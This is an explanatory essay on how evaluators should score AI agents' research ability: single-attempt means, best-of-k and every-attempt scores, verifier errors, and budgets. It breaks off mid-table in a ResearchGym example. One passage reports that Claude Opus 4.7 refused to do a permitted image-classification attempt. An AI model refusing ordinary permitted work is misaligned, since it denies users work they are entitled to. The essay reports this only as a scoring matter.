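# Should claims about AI's research abilities rest on the best of several attempts or on a single one?

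## What do single-attempt, best-of-k and every-attempt scores measure?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a code editor and a command line to carry out work in many steps. To measure how well agents can do AI research, evaluators give them AI research tasks, which are bounded problems in machine-learning research or engineering with a fixed scoring rule. Examples include speeding up a training script or building a more accurate image classifier. An attempt is one run of an agent on a task, from a fresh start to a final submission, within a stated limit of time or money. An agent rarely does the same thing twice, so several attempts at one task give a range of results, and evaluators have to decide which number to report.

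In *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), Moonshot's model Kimi K2.6 made five attempts at a forecasting problem. It was given a working program that predicts an electricity transformer's readings 96 hours ahead, and had forty minutes on a single graphics processor to make it more accurate. The starting program had a mean squared error of 0.384, where lower is better. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.3848 over the five attempts, which is no improvement. Its best attempt reached 0.3689, the lowest error that any of the seven agents in the study achieved on this task. The other four attempts must have averaged about 0.389, so at least one produced a less accurate forecaster than the starting program. An evaluator could accurately report that the agent does not improve the program on average, that it built the study's best forecaster for this task, or that it cannot be relied on to improve the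 program every time. These reports would give readers quite different ideas of the agent.

Much of the spread arises because a language model draws each token (a word or fragment of a word) from a probability distribution, and every later token depends on the ones before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, and finds that two runs of the same agent typically diverge within the first one percent of their text. In one pair, the model wrote identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then proposed to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory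 makes the model always choose its most likely token, delayed the divergence but did not remove it. In machine-learning tasks, the training runs that the agent launches add more randomness.

### Pass/fail tasks

The single-attempt score is the expected result of one attempt, which evaluators estimate by averaging over attempts. On pass/fail tasks, evaluators call this pass@1. Best-of-k is the highest score among k attempts at the same task. Its pass/fail version, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The every-attempt score, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in settings such as customer service, introduced pass^k for work that demands consistency. It contrasted pass^k with pass@k, which researchers had been using for programming problems, where automatic tests can pick out a correct program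 from wrong ones. Pass@k counts a success even if nobody could have told which attempt succeeded, so turning a high pass@k into usable work requires a selector (a test, a visible score, another model or a person) to pick the right attempt.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence, for a single task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

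pass^k = p^k

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and that p is the same for each. Starting every attempt from a clean copy of the task helps, but shared conditions can still make their outcomes correlated. Suppose all attempts in a batch use the same installed software, which gives the agent a 60% chance of success per attempt in half of the batches and no chance in the other half. The average success rate is 30%. With p = 0.3 and k = 10, the formula gives a pass@k of 97%, but the true figure is about 50%, because every attempt fails in half of the batches.

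Even when attempts are independent, very different agents can have the same average score. Agent A succeeds 30% of the time on each of ten tasks, while Agent B always solves three of them and never solves the other seven. Both have a single-attempt score of 30%.

| Attempts per task (k) | Agent A, pass@k | Agent A, pass^k | Agent B, pass@k | Agent B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
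| 2 | 51% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% | 30% | 30% |

With ten attempts per task and a good selector, agent A will solve nearly every task, but a user can't rely on it to solve any of them in a single attempt. Repeated attempts don't help agent B, which always solves three of the tasks and never solves the other seven. Their shared 30% score doesn't show this difference, and which agent is the better researcher depends on what the user needs.

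The example also shows why the formulas have to be applied to each task before averaging. Agent B scores 30%, and putting p = 0.3 into the formula gives a pass@10 of 97%, even though the agent has no chance on most of the tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes a less extreme case, in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Working task by task at k = 5 gives a pass@k of 75% and a pass^k of 8%. Putting the pooled 35% into the formulas gives 88% and 0.5%. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, pooling overstates pass@k, because extra attempts add little on tasks the agent would have solved anyway, and understates pass^k, because the agent keeps succeeding on the easy tasks.

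Training can raise a model's single-attempt score without detectably changing its best-of-k score. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning (further training that rewards success) on about 500 business tasks in five groups. The mean pass rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in every group, but the difference in pass@k at five and at twenty attempts per task was too small to distinguish from zero. The fine-tuned model succeeded more often at tasks the original could already solve occasionally, but it could solve few new ones. Pass@20 alone would have shown almost no progress, while readers who saw only pass@1 might have concluded that the model could now solve a wider range of tasks.

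An average score can be taken over attempts or over tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on 36 long AI research and development tasks with three runs each, averages the valid runs within each task and then gives every task equal weight. This equals the plain average over all runs when none are missing, but the two can differ when some are. For example, if an agent succeeds in all five attempts at one task and fails in the only valid attempt at another, the average over attempts is 83% and the average over tasks is 50%.

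More attempts at the same tasks give a more precise estimate of how an agent does on those tasks, but they do little to support a claim about AI research tasks in general. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu obtained an average success rate of 48%. The standard error was 2.5 percentage points when the 400 results were treated as independent, and 7.3 points after accounting for the fact that they came from only 20 tasks.

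Time horizon, a common measure of AI progress, has the same ambiguity as the example of agents A and B. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It might solve each of those tasks half of the time, in which case four attempts at a task would include at least one success 94% of the time. Or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case further attempts would add nothing.

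### Graded scores

Many AI research tasks have no natural pass mark. A classifier, for example, might gain one point of accuracy or ten. For such tasks, best-of-k is the expected maximum score, which is the highest score among k attempts, averaged over many repetitions of all k attempts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training methods, uses this definition to extend pass@k beyond pass/fail results. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent form for scores between 0 and 1. If p(t) is the chance that one attempt scores at least t, then best-of-k is the average of 1 − (1 − p(t))^k over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. Best-of-k is therefore pass@k averaged over every possible pass mark, and the two are identical when the only possible scores are 0 and 1.

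The expected minimum is the counterpart of pass^k. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses it as its primary measure. Each model has to build a working AI agent three times for each of seven tasks, and its score is the expected lowest result across the three builds.

The three scores can differ widely for the same set of attempts. Suppose three attempts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5. Two attempts drawn from the three could be 0.2 and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.5 and 0.8, so the expected best of two is the average of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, which is 0.7. The expected worst of two is 0.3.

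Some evaluations of research agents report both average and best-of-k scores. *FML-bench* (2026) reports the mean of three rounds on 18 AI research tasks in its main results and the best of three in an appendix, where it describes the best-of-three view as a "capacity / ceiling question". "Capacity" fits better than "ceiling" because the best of three shows what an agent can reach in three attempts, and a fourth might score higher.

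### Estimating the scores from a limited number of attempts

In practice, evaluators estimate best-of-k using the same method as the sum over pairs in the small case above. They run more than k attempts, take the highest score in every possible group of k, and average those scores. For pass/fail tasks, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives a formula for this. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent succeeds in three of ten attempts, there are 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. Putting the observed rate of 30% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 83%. This shortcut is too low on average, and the same shortcut for pass^k is too high. A pass@k figure is therefore easier to trust when its source gives n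 as well as k.

When n equals k, the attempts form only one group. The best score from five attempts is still an unbiased estimate of the expected best of five, but it is a single observation, so it doesn't show how much the best score might differ in the next five.

Averages are also noisy, though less so. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times over all 500 software tasks and found that the score from a single pass could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass. They calculate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a true improvement of two points takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. Benchmarks of AI research usually have far fewer tasks, and each attempt can occupy an expensive processor for an hour or more.

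### Two studies of research tasks

The forecasting problem that Kimi K2.6 faced belongs to a benchmark of seven research challenges: language modelling, image classification, image segmentation, prediction from molecular graphs, prediction from tables, time-series forecasting and text classification. Kampa and colleagues gave each agent a simple working program, a locked script for scoring and between 40 and 120 minutes on one processor, with no internet access and, on six of the seven tasks, no pretrained models. Seven agents made five attempts at each task in April 2026, 245 attempts in all. The main results use means, because the authors wanted "typical performance rather than isolated outliers", and an appendix lists the best attempts. On segmentation, tables and text the same agent led on both counts. On the other four tasks the leader changed:

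| Task and measure | Leader by mean | Leader by best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling (bits per byte, lower is better) | Claude Opus 4.7, 2.086 | GPT-5.5, 1.973 |
| Image classification (accuracy) | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.690 | GPT-5.5, 0.716 |
| Molecular graphs (area under the ROC curve, higher is better) | GPT-5.5, 0.778 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.803 |
| Time-series forecasting (squared error, lower is better) | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.376 | Kimi K2.6, 0.369 |

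Language modelling is the clearest case. GPT-5.5's winning entry combined four small language models with a simpler statistical model as a fallback, and the agent built such a combination in only one of its five attempts. Its other four attempts averaged about 2.127, behind the mean of Claude Opus 4.7. The best score shows that GPT-5.5 can come up with this approach, and the mean reflects how rarely it did. Someone who plans to run the agent once should therefore care mostly about the mean, while someone who can run it five times and keep the winner has good reason to look at the best score.

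Other changes in which agent ranks first rest on differences too small to support conclusions. On molecular graphs, GPT-5.5's mean was 0.001 higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, while the standard deviation across GPT-5.5's attempts was 0.039. On image classification, only 0.0013 separated the top three agents when ranked by best attempt. A second set of five attempts could easily change either ranking.

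How failed attempts are counted matters more than these small gaps. Six of the 245 attempts produced no valid score: three saved their models in a form that the scoring script could not load, two failed because of the agent's own bugs, and in one Claude Opus 4.7 refused to do the work. The published means exclude these attempts, and success rates are reported separately. Excluding a failure does not change a best-of-five score as long as another attempt succeeds. But a strict single-attempt score should include failures, because anyone who runs the agent once might get one. Claude Opus 4.7 refused an image classification attempt, so its mean of 0.690 on that task covers only four attempts. Counting the refusal as no improvement on the starting program lowers the mean to about 0.620 and moves the model from first place to fourth.

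The overall ranking is just as sensitive to how attempts are scored. It uses each agent's average relative improvement over the starting program across the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 0.302, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.293 and GPT-5.5 at 0.287. If every failed attempt counts as no improvement, both Claude models drop to about 0.273, and GPT-5.5, which had no failures, comes first. Ranked by best attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tie at 0.325.

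Even a single-attempt score in this benchmark involves some selection. An agent can save many versions of its model during the allotted time, and the scoring system selects the best one. On four of the seven tasks, the final score comes from validation data, which developers use to tune models, so part of a high score there may reflect tuning to the test. Evaluators decide what counts as one attempt, and if they allow selection within it, the single-attempt score includes some of the benefit of best-of-k.

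The second study, *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), has pass/fail results. It introduced AutoExperiment, a benchmark built from machine-learning papers. The agent receives a paper, the paper's code with key functions removed, and the command that runs the experiment. It has to write the missing functions and get the experiment to work. The study found a significant gap between pass@1 and pass@5, and cites it as a reason to work on verifiers, which are selectors that check whether an attempt has succeeded. An agent exactly like B would show no gap. An agent like A, with the same 35% chance on every task, would rise to about 88% with five attempts. A much smaller rise would mean that many of an agent's failures are on tasks it hardly ever solves.

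On tasks other than research, agents fall at different points between A and B. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's Astra model five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. The model solved 42 tasks every time and six never, for a pass@1 of 87.2% and a pass@5 of 88.0%. One of the software agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested was closer to A. It scored 34.4% on a single attempt, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, and solved 15.5% all five times.

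Five attempts also provide little information about the lowest-scoring tasks. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all five 59% of the time, leaving it with the same record as an agent that has no chance at all. The difference matters to somebody planning a hundred attempts, because the first agent would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

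## What does a developer gain by running many attempts in parallel?

A developer that makes a hundred attempts at speeding up a training script will install the fastest version and delete the rest, so the average speed of the hundred doesn't affect its training runs. The strongest case for best-of-k as a measure of what agents can contribute to research comes from work like this, where the developer can compare results and copy the best one. The other ninety-nine attempts use little besides computing time, and the developer can use the fastest script in every later training run. Customer service is different because each attempt serves another customer, and one excellent answer doesn't help the people who received bad ones.

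How much a developer gains from running k attempts in parallel depends on how quickly the best result improves as k grows. The developer benefits only if it can tell which result is best.

### Parallel paths before AI agents

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that the US Air Force had most reason to run competing weapons projects in parallel when it wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design would work best, and could build prototypes for a small fraction of the cost of the whole system.

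In a 1961 paper he illustrated the argument with a fighter aircraft, and Scherer (2011) reexamines the numbers in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Flight tests then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once, finish a good one if it has one, and drop the others.

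| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

A second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having at least one good design from 40% to 64%, which saves an average of $12 million in later development. Two prototypes are therefore both cheaper and faster than one. Each prototype after the second costs more than it saves in development, so it is worth building only for the time it saves. Nelson priced a month's delay at $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best number.

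An agent's attempt serves as a prototype when a small experiment decides what goes into a large training run. If a poor choice would waste the large run, a hundred small experiments can be worth the relatively little compute they use, even though most of them produce nothing useful.

Scherer objects that Nelson compared only prototypes built at the same time. The Air Force could instead build one, drop it if it was poor, and build another, up to three in all. This costs $80.4 million on average, less than any row of the table, but takes 65.7 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the total is $146.1 million, which is worse than building three at once. Building them in turn would be better if a month's delay cost less than about half a million dollars. In Scherer's own models, when each trial has a 1% chance of success, spreading the trials over two rounds earns substantially more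 than running them all together, because an early success makes the second round unnecessary. Third and fourth rounds add little. The case for working in turn is stronger if researchers learn from their failures.

This objection applies better to AI agents than to aircraft. An agent's attempt takes hours or days instead of 20 months, so running attempts one after another causes less delay, and the agent can read the record of the last attempt before it starts the next. Best-of-k leaves out this learning because every attempt starts afresh, so it may understate what a developer could get from the same total budget.

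### How the best score grows with k

Suppose that an agent's scores on a task follow a normal distribution. The expected best of k attempts is then the mean plus a certain number of standard deviations, and that number depends only on k. No exact formula for it exists, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

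expected maximum ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln k) + 0.942)^4 standard deviations above the mean

This comes to 1.54 at k = 10, 2.50 at k = 100 and 3.24 at k = 1,000. The third column below applies these figures to an imaginary agent that trains image classifiers with a mean accuracy of 70% and a standard deviation of two points. The last column is for attempts that share half of their variance.

| Attempts (k) | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best accuracy, independent attempts | Expected best accuracy, half of the variance shared |
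|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 100 | 2.50 | 75.0% | 73.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 76.5% | 74.6% |

If attempts are independent, going from one to ten adds 3.1 points to the best score. The next ninety add 1.9 points, and the nine hundred after that add 1.5. The best score also becomes more predictable. Its standard deviation is about 59% of a single attempt's when there are ten attempts, and 43% when there are a hundred.

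The gain is a multiple of the standard deviation, so repetition helps an erratic agent most. A second agent with a mean of 69% and a standard deviation of four points would average one point less than the imaginary agent on a single attempt, but its best of ten would average 75.2%, two points more.

The slow growth is not peculiar to the normal distribution. Let X be the score of one attempt, M the best of k, and t any positive number. The exponential function curves upwards, so e^(t × mean of M) is at most the mean of e^(tM). The largest of k positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, so the mean of e^(tM) is at most k times the mean of e^(tX). Taking logarithms gives

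mean of M ≤ (ln k + ln(mean of e^(tX))) / t

If the mean of e^(tX) is finite for some positive t, where X is the score on one attempt, the expected best score of k attempts rises no faster than ln k. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bound is tightest at t = √(2 ln k), where it also equals √(2 ln k). Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses this bound to show diminishing returns, though the bound is too high to use as an estimate when k is small.

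The bound fails when a few results are enormously better than the rest. Scherer reports this pattern in profits from inventions, with the top tenth of innovations earning 48% to 93% of all profits in the samples studied. To simulate such returns, he drew 40 sets of 100 payoffs from a log-normal distribution. The average payoff was $7,032, while the highest in each set averaged $334,532, about 48 times as much. If agents' ideas vary this much in value, the hundredth attempt could be worth far more than the normal distribution implies. Benchmark scores can't show whether ideas vary this much, because most scores have an upper limit, unlike the value of a research idea.

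On pass/fail tasks, more attempts have produced large gains. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that a model solved 15.9% of a set of software-repair tasks with one attempt each and 56% with 250, a gain of about five percentage points for each doubling of attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes this as brute force with logarithmic returns to computing, which is practical where a developer can check answers easily.

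### Shared blind spots

Attempts by the same model have much in common, such as the starting program and the model's usual approach to a problem. Repetition can't improve the part of the score that these determine. If a fraction ρ of the variance in scores is common to all the attempts in a batch, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With half of the variance in common, a thousand attempts gain 2.29 standard deviations, less than a hundred independent attempts would. With four fifths in common, they gain 1.45, less than ten independent attempts would.

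In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured the effect on pass/fail problems, using public records of thousands of attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, succeeded in 27% of attempts on average. Putting that average into the pass@k formula gives a 96% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but the true figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

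Mixing Gemma-7B's attempts with Llama's added only 1.6 percentage points. It would have added about five if the two models had failed independently, but their success rates across the problems had a correlation of 0.80, and both solved the same 38 problems less than 5% of the time. Similarly, all 175 agent systems whose results Iyengar collected failed on the same 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

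A second model is worth including only if it does better than the first on the tasks that the first still fails after all its attempts. Scherer warns that human research has a similar problem: an organisation that favours certain broad approaches will keep hitting the same targets. So a developer with money for a hundred attempts would probably gain more by starting them from different ideas than by repeating the same instructions.

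### Picking the winner

In Nelson's example, flight tests show without error which designs are good. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) likewise describes managers who keep several approaches going "until a clear choice can be made". But a developer with a hundred results from an agent can't always tell which is best.

Suppose an agent is right in 20% of its attempts, and an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The developer runs ten attempts and uses the first answer the checker accepts. The checker accepts 28% of all answers (the 20% that are right plus a tenth of the 80% that are wrong), so 71% of accepted answers (20/28) are right. The chance that it accepts at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.72^10, or 96%, so the developer has a 69% chance (96% × 71%) of ending up with a correct answer. Pass@10 for the same agent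 is 89%.

Iyengar proves the general formula. If a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then

chance of using a correct answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The formula also holds if the developer picks at random among the accepted answers. As k grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the expression approaches a / s, the share of accepted answers that are right.

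| Attempts (k) | Pass@k | Developer uses a correct answer | Developer uses a wrong answer | Checker accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 28% | 4% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 71% | 29% | nearly 0% |

Even this checker raises the developer's success rate from 20% to 69%. More attempts with the same checker could not raise it above 71%, but if the checker passed only 1% of wrong answers, ten attempts would raise it to 87%.

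False acceptances do more damage on hard tasks, where repeated attempts look most attractive. If the agent has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, a hundred attempts will contain a correct answer 87% of the time. But the original checker would accept 11.8% of all attempts, made up of the 2% that are correct and another 9.8% that are wrong, so only 17% of the accepted answers would be correct. A claim that the agent "can solve" such a task in a hundred attempts would be true, but a developer with this checker would still use a wrong answer about five times out of six.

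False rejections do less harm. A checker that rejected half of all correct answers but never accepted a wrong one would give the original agent a 65% chance of success with ten attempts and 98.5% with forty. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish the two kinds of error and conclude that false acceptances limit repeated sampling at any budget. They tested models on short programming problems, using each benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Some weak models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, with any number of attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

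Stroebl and colleagues also awarded one point for using a correct program and deducted several for using a wrong one that had passed the tests. With a penalty of four points, all four models in that comparison scored best with five or fewer attempts, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. The number is small because agents solve the easy tasks in their first few attempts. Later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. When the penalty was low, some models, such as Code Llama, scored best with many more attempts. All of these models are now old, but the limit follows from the arithmetic and applies to any agent whose checker lets wrong answers through.

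A better agent doesn't remove the problem, and its remaining errors may be harder to catch. Iyengar measured what share of wrong solutions to one set of programming problems passed the original tests. The share was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was wrong less often, but its wrong programs were more plausible. The 10% in the example therefore depends on both the agent and the checker, and a developer has to measure it again whenever it changes the agent.

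Asking more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges' errors were less alike, nine verdicts added 4.8 points with 64 attempts. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of research in economic theory with language models, describes the same danger for proofs. If the model that proposes a result and the model that tries to refute it both accept a false lemma, the error goes unnoticed.

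### Visible scores and later judgements

Best-of-k most accurately reflects what a developer can gain when the agent can see the score that matters. A developer that wants a faster training script can time every candidate and check that it still produces a good model. Formal mathematics also fits, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. In its safety tests, Google similarly uses the maximum score when the agent can see its scores and the mean when it can't.

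Many research results are not properly tested until later. An improvement in a small model may vanish in a large one, or a paper's explanation of an effect may turn out to be wrong. When choosing among attempts, the developer has only a proxy for their true value, such as accuracy on a small test set or another model's rating. Suppose the proxy and the true value are both normally distributed, with correlation r. Choosing the best of k attempts by the proxy then improves the true value by only r times the figures given earlier. With r = 0.5, the gain is 0.77 standard deviations from ten attempts, 1.25 from a hundred and 1.62 from a thousand. So choosing from a thousand attempts with this proxy works about as well as choosing from ten with a perfect measure.

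The chance that the attempt with the best proxy score is truly the best falls as k grows. Gwern notes that for any correlation short of perfect, this chance approaches 1/k, the same as picking at random. The chosen attempt will still usually be well above average, but its proxy score will overstate how good it is. The attempt chosen from a thousand is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 1.62 on the true value. To measure its gain, a developer should test the chosen attempt again on fresh data.

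Building a trustworthy automatic score is also hard. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in its own checkers. Twenty-four of them rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the agent. False rejections make best-of-k scores too low, and a developer who relied on such a checker would throw away good results.

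### How many attempts a budget buys

A developer doesn't choose k freely. It has a total budget, and

k = total budget / (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it)

rounded down to a whole number. A benchmark that sets a time or spending limit therefore also decides how much of an agent's potential its score can show.

Joel Becker of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and a co-author argue in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that these limits are usually too tight. In their view, an agent has had enough tokens when its performance stops rising or, if cost matters, when it has spent more than a person would on the same task. Their argument began with RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended AI research tasks. Its developers expected the models of the time, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to stop improving after a few attempts. Performance seemed to level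 off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but more data showed that it kept rising.

An agent's score in a single long attempt on RE-Bench usually levels off. Becker and his co-author reply that the agent could avoid this by dividing its time into many short attempts, each from a fresh start, and submitting the one with the highest score. This is possible because RE-Bench tasks typically let the agent see its score as it works. One long attempt can therefore contain a best-of-k. On such tasks, much of the difference between single-attempt and best-of-k scores reflects the size of the budget, and a single-attempt score with a generous limit can equal a best-of-20 with a tight one. An agent that can't see its score can still make twenty short attempts, but it won't know which one to submit.

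Becker and his co-author give three further examples:

| Benchmark | Task | Reason to think the labour inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Improve a base language model by further training, with 10 hours on one processor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, and longer runs tended to score higher |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch | People scored about twice as high as the best agent, but had four times as long |
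| WeirdML | Solve 19 unusual machine-learning problems | A person would need a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, while agents spent at most a few dollars per run |

Of these examples, WeirdML gives the clearest support because the difference in spending is so large. If a run costs $3 and a person's work costs $300, the human budget would buy a hundred runs. The other two are weaker. In PostTrainBench, longer runs may have scored higher because agents with a promising approach kept going. If so, making the other agents continue would help less than the correlation implies. The human result on PaperBench is the best of three attempts, so part of the gap may come from picking the best attempt and not from time. Agents at PaperBench's release in April 2025 also stopped improving after a few hours, and it is a prediction that 2026 agents would use more time well.

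A reader of the post replied that best-of-k brings logarithmic returns at best, and probably somewhat worse, and that the interesting methods are those that scale better. The mathematics above supports this for most score distributions. But it doesn't refute the original argument, because going from one run to a hundred gains 2.5 standard deviations if the scores are normal, independent and visible, and that could change many comparisons with people. The reply is a stronger objection to scaling further, since going from a hundred runs to a thousand would add another 0.74 standard deviations and bring the cost to ten times that of the person. Becker and his co-author say the limits of this kind of scaling are unclear. They expect it to suit large software projects that divide into parts, and experiments where it helps to try many cheap options.

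The comparison with human wages also has to include the cost of having people check the results. Suppose a day of a researcher's work costs $1,200 and an agent's attempt costs $60. The day's wages would pay for 20 attempts. If checking each one takes $75 of an expert's time, the cost per attempt rises to $135 and the same money pays for 8.

Take again the agent that is right 20% of the time and the automatic checker that passes 10% of wrong answers. Assume that the automatic checker is free and that the expert never makes a mistake. The developer could spend the $1,200 in several ways:

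| Method of checking | Attempts | Developer uses a correct answer | Developer uses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checker only | 20 | 71% | 29% |
| Expert checks every attempt | 8 | 83% | 0% |
| Expert checks what the automatic checker accepts | 14 | 96% | 0% |

The last method works best because the expert checks only the 28% of attempts that the automatic checker accepts, which lowers the average cost of expert checking from $75 to $21 per attempt. A mediocre automatic checker is therefore more useful for choosing which attempts an expert should check than for making the final decision.

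The developer can also save money by running attempts one at a time, as Scherer recommends. If the expert checks each attempt as it arrives and the developer stops at the first correct answer, the second method still has an 83% chance of success but uses 4.2 attempts on average and costs about $560. Iyengar found smaller savings on programming-contest problems, where stopping at the first accepted answer cut spending by 5% to 25% with about the same success rate. Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

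No fixed rule for dividing a budget did well in every setting Iyengar tested. Always using the strongest model failed at the smallest budgets, which were too small for even one attempt by Llama-3-70B, while three attempts by the smaller Llama model solved 36% of the mathematics problems. Checking every answer as often as possible was never the best choice. For an agent that repairs software, discarding the patches that a model-based checker rejected lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had only one attempt, because some of those patches were correct. With four or more attempts, strict checking helped. Iyengar instead proposes running a small pilot on tasks with known answers, measuring the agent's and the checker's error rates, and planning from those. In each setting, a version of this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan identified in hindsight.

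Such planning can't avoid the cost of human judgement. If judging each result took $540 of an expert's time, as could easily happen with a new research finding, the $1,200 would buy two attempts and a 36% chance of success. Cheaper agents would help only a little, because even if the attempts were free, $1,200 would pay for just 16 of the $75 checks or two of the $540 ones.

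## What does the best result ever obtained show about an AI system?

Whether an AI system can produce a certain result at all is a question about its ceiling, the best result it can produce when effort and the number of attempts are hardly limited. One success, at whatever cost, is enough to show that it can. A developer that pays for every attempt and every check, however, needs to know how often an agent succeeds.

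One valid success proves that an AI system can achieve a result. Failures can't prove that it can't, because the next attempt might succeed, or the agent might need a larger budget or better tools. They do limit how high the success rate is likely to be. An agent that succeeds in more than 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of its attempts would fail n independent attempts in a row less than 5% of the time. By this standard, five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%, and a hundred failures with one of up to 3%. The same limits apply when developers cite failed attempts as evidence that a model isn't dangerous.

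*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports an attempt to find the limit of what GPT-5 could solve. Epoch AI picked ten problems from its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath that GPT-5 had failed in 32 runs, and gave the model another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them. For any one of those problems, 132 failures make a success rate above about 2% unlikely. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would solve less than half of the benchmark however many attempts it had. The estimate applies to one model with one set of tools.

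A single success is also poor evidence of how often an agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds once in three attempts may have a one-in-three chance each time, but an agent with a 1.7% chance would also succeed at least once in three attempts 5% of the time.

### One success in fifteen attempts

For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five research environments from papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They kept each paper's data, scoring scripts and baselines (the older methods used for comparison) but removed the paper's own method. An agent running GPT-5 had to invent a method that beat the strongest baseline. It made three attempts per environment, each with up to 12 hours on one processor and $10 of model use. It could search the web and the literature, but the researchers blocked pages about the original papers.

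The agent beat the strongest baseline in one of its 15 attempts. On average it completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, which mostly involved testing a method on further datasets. Yet the one winning attempt also beat the method in the original paper, a Spotlight at the ICML 2025 conference. That paper is about explaining which parts of a time series lead a model to its prediction, and it judges explanations by two main scores, where higher is better:

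| | CPD (A) | CPD (Z) |
|---|---|---|
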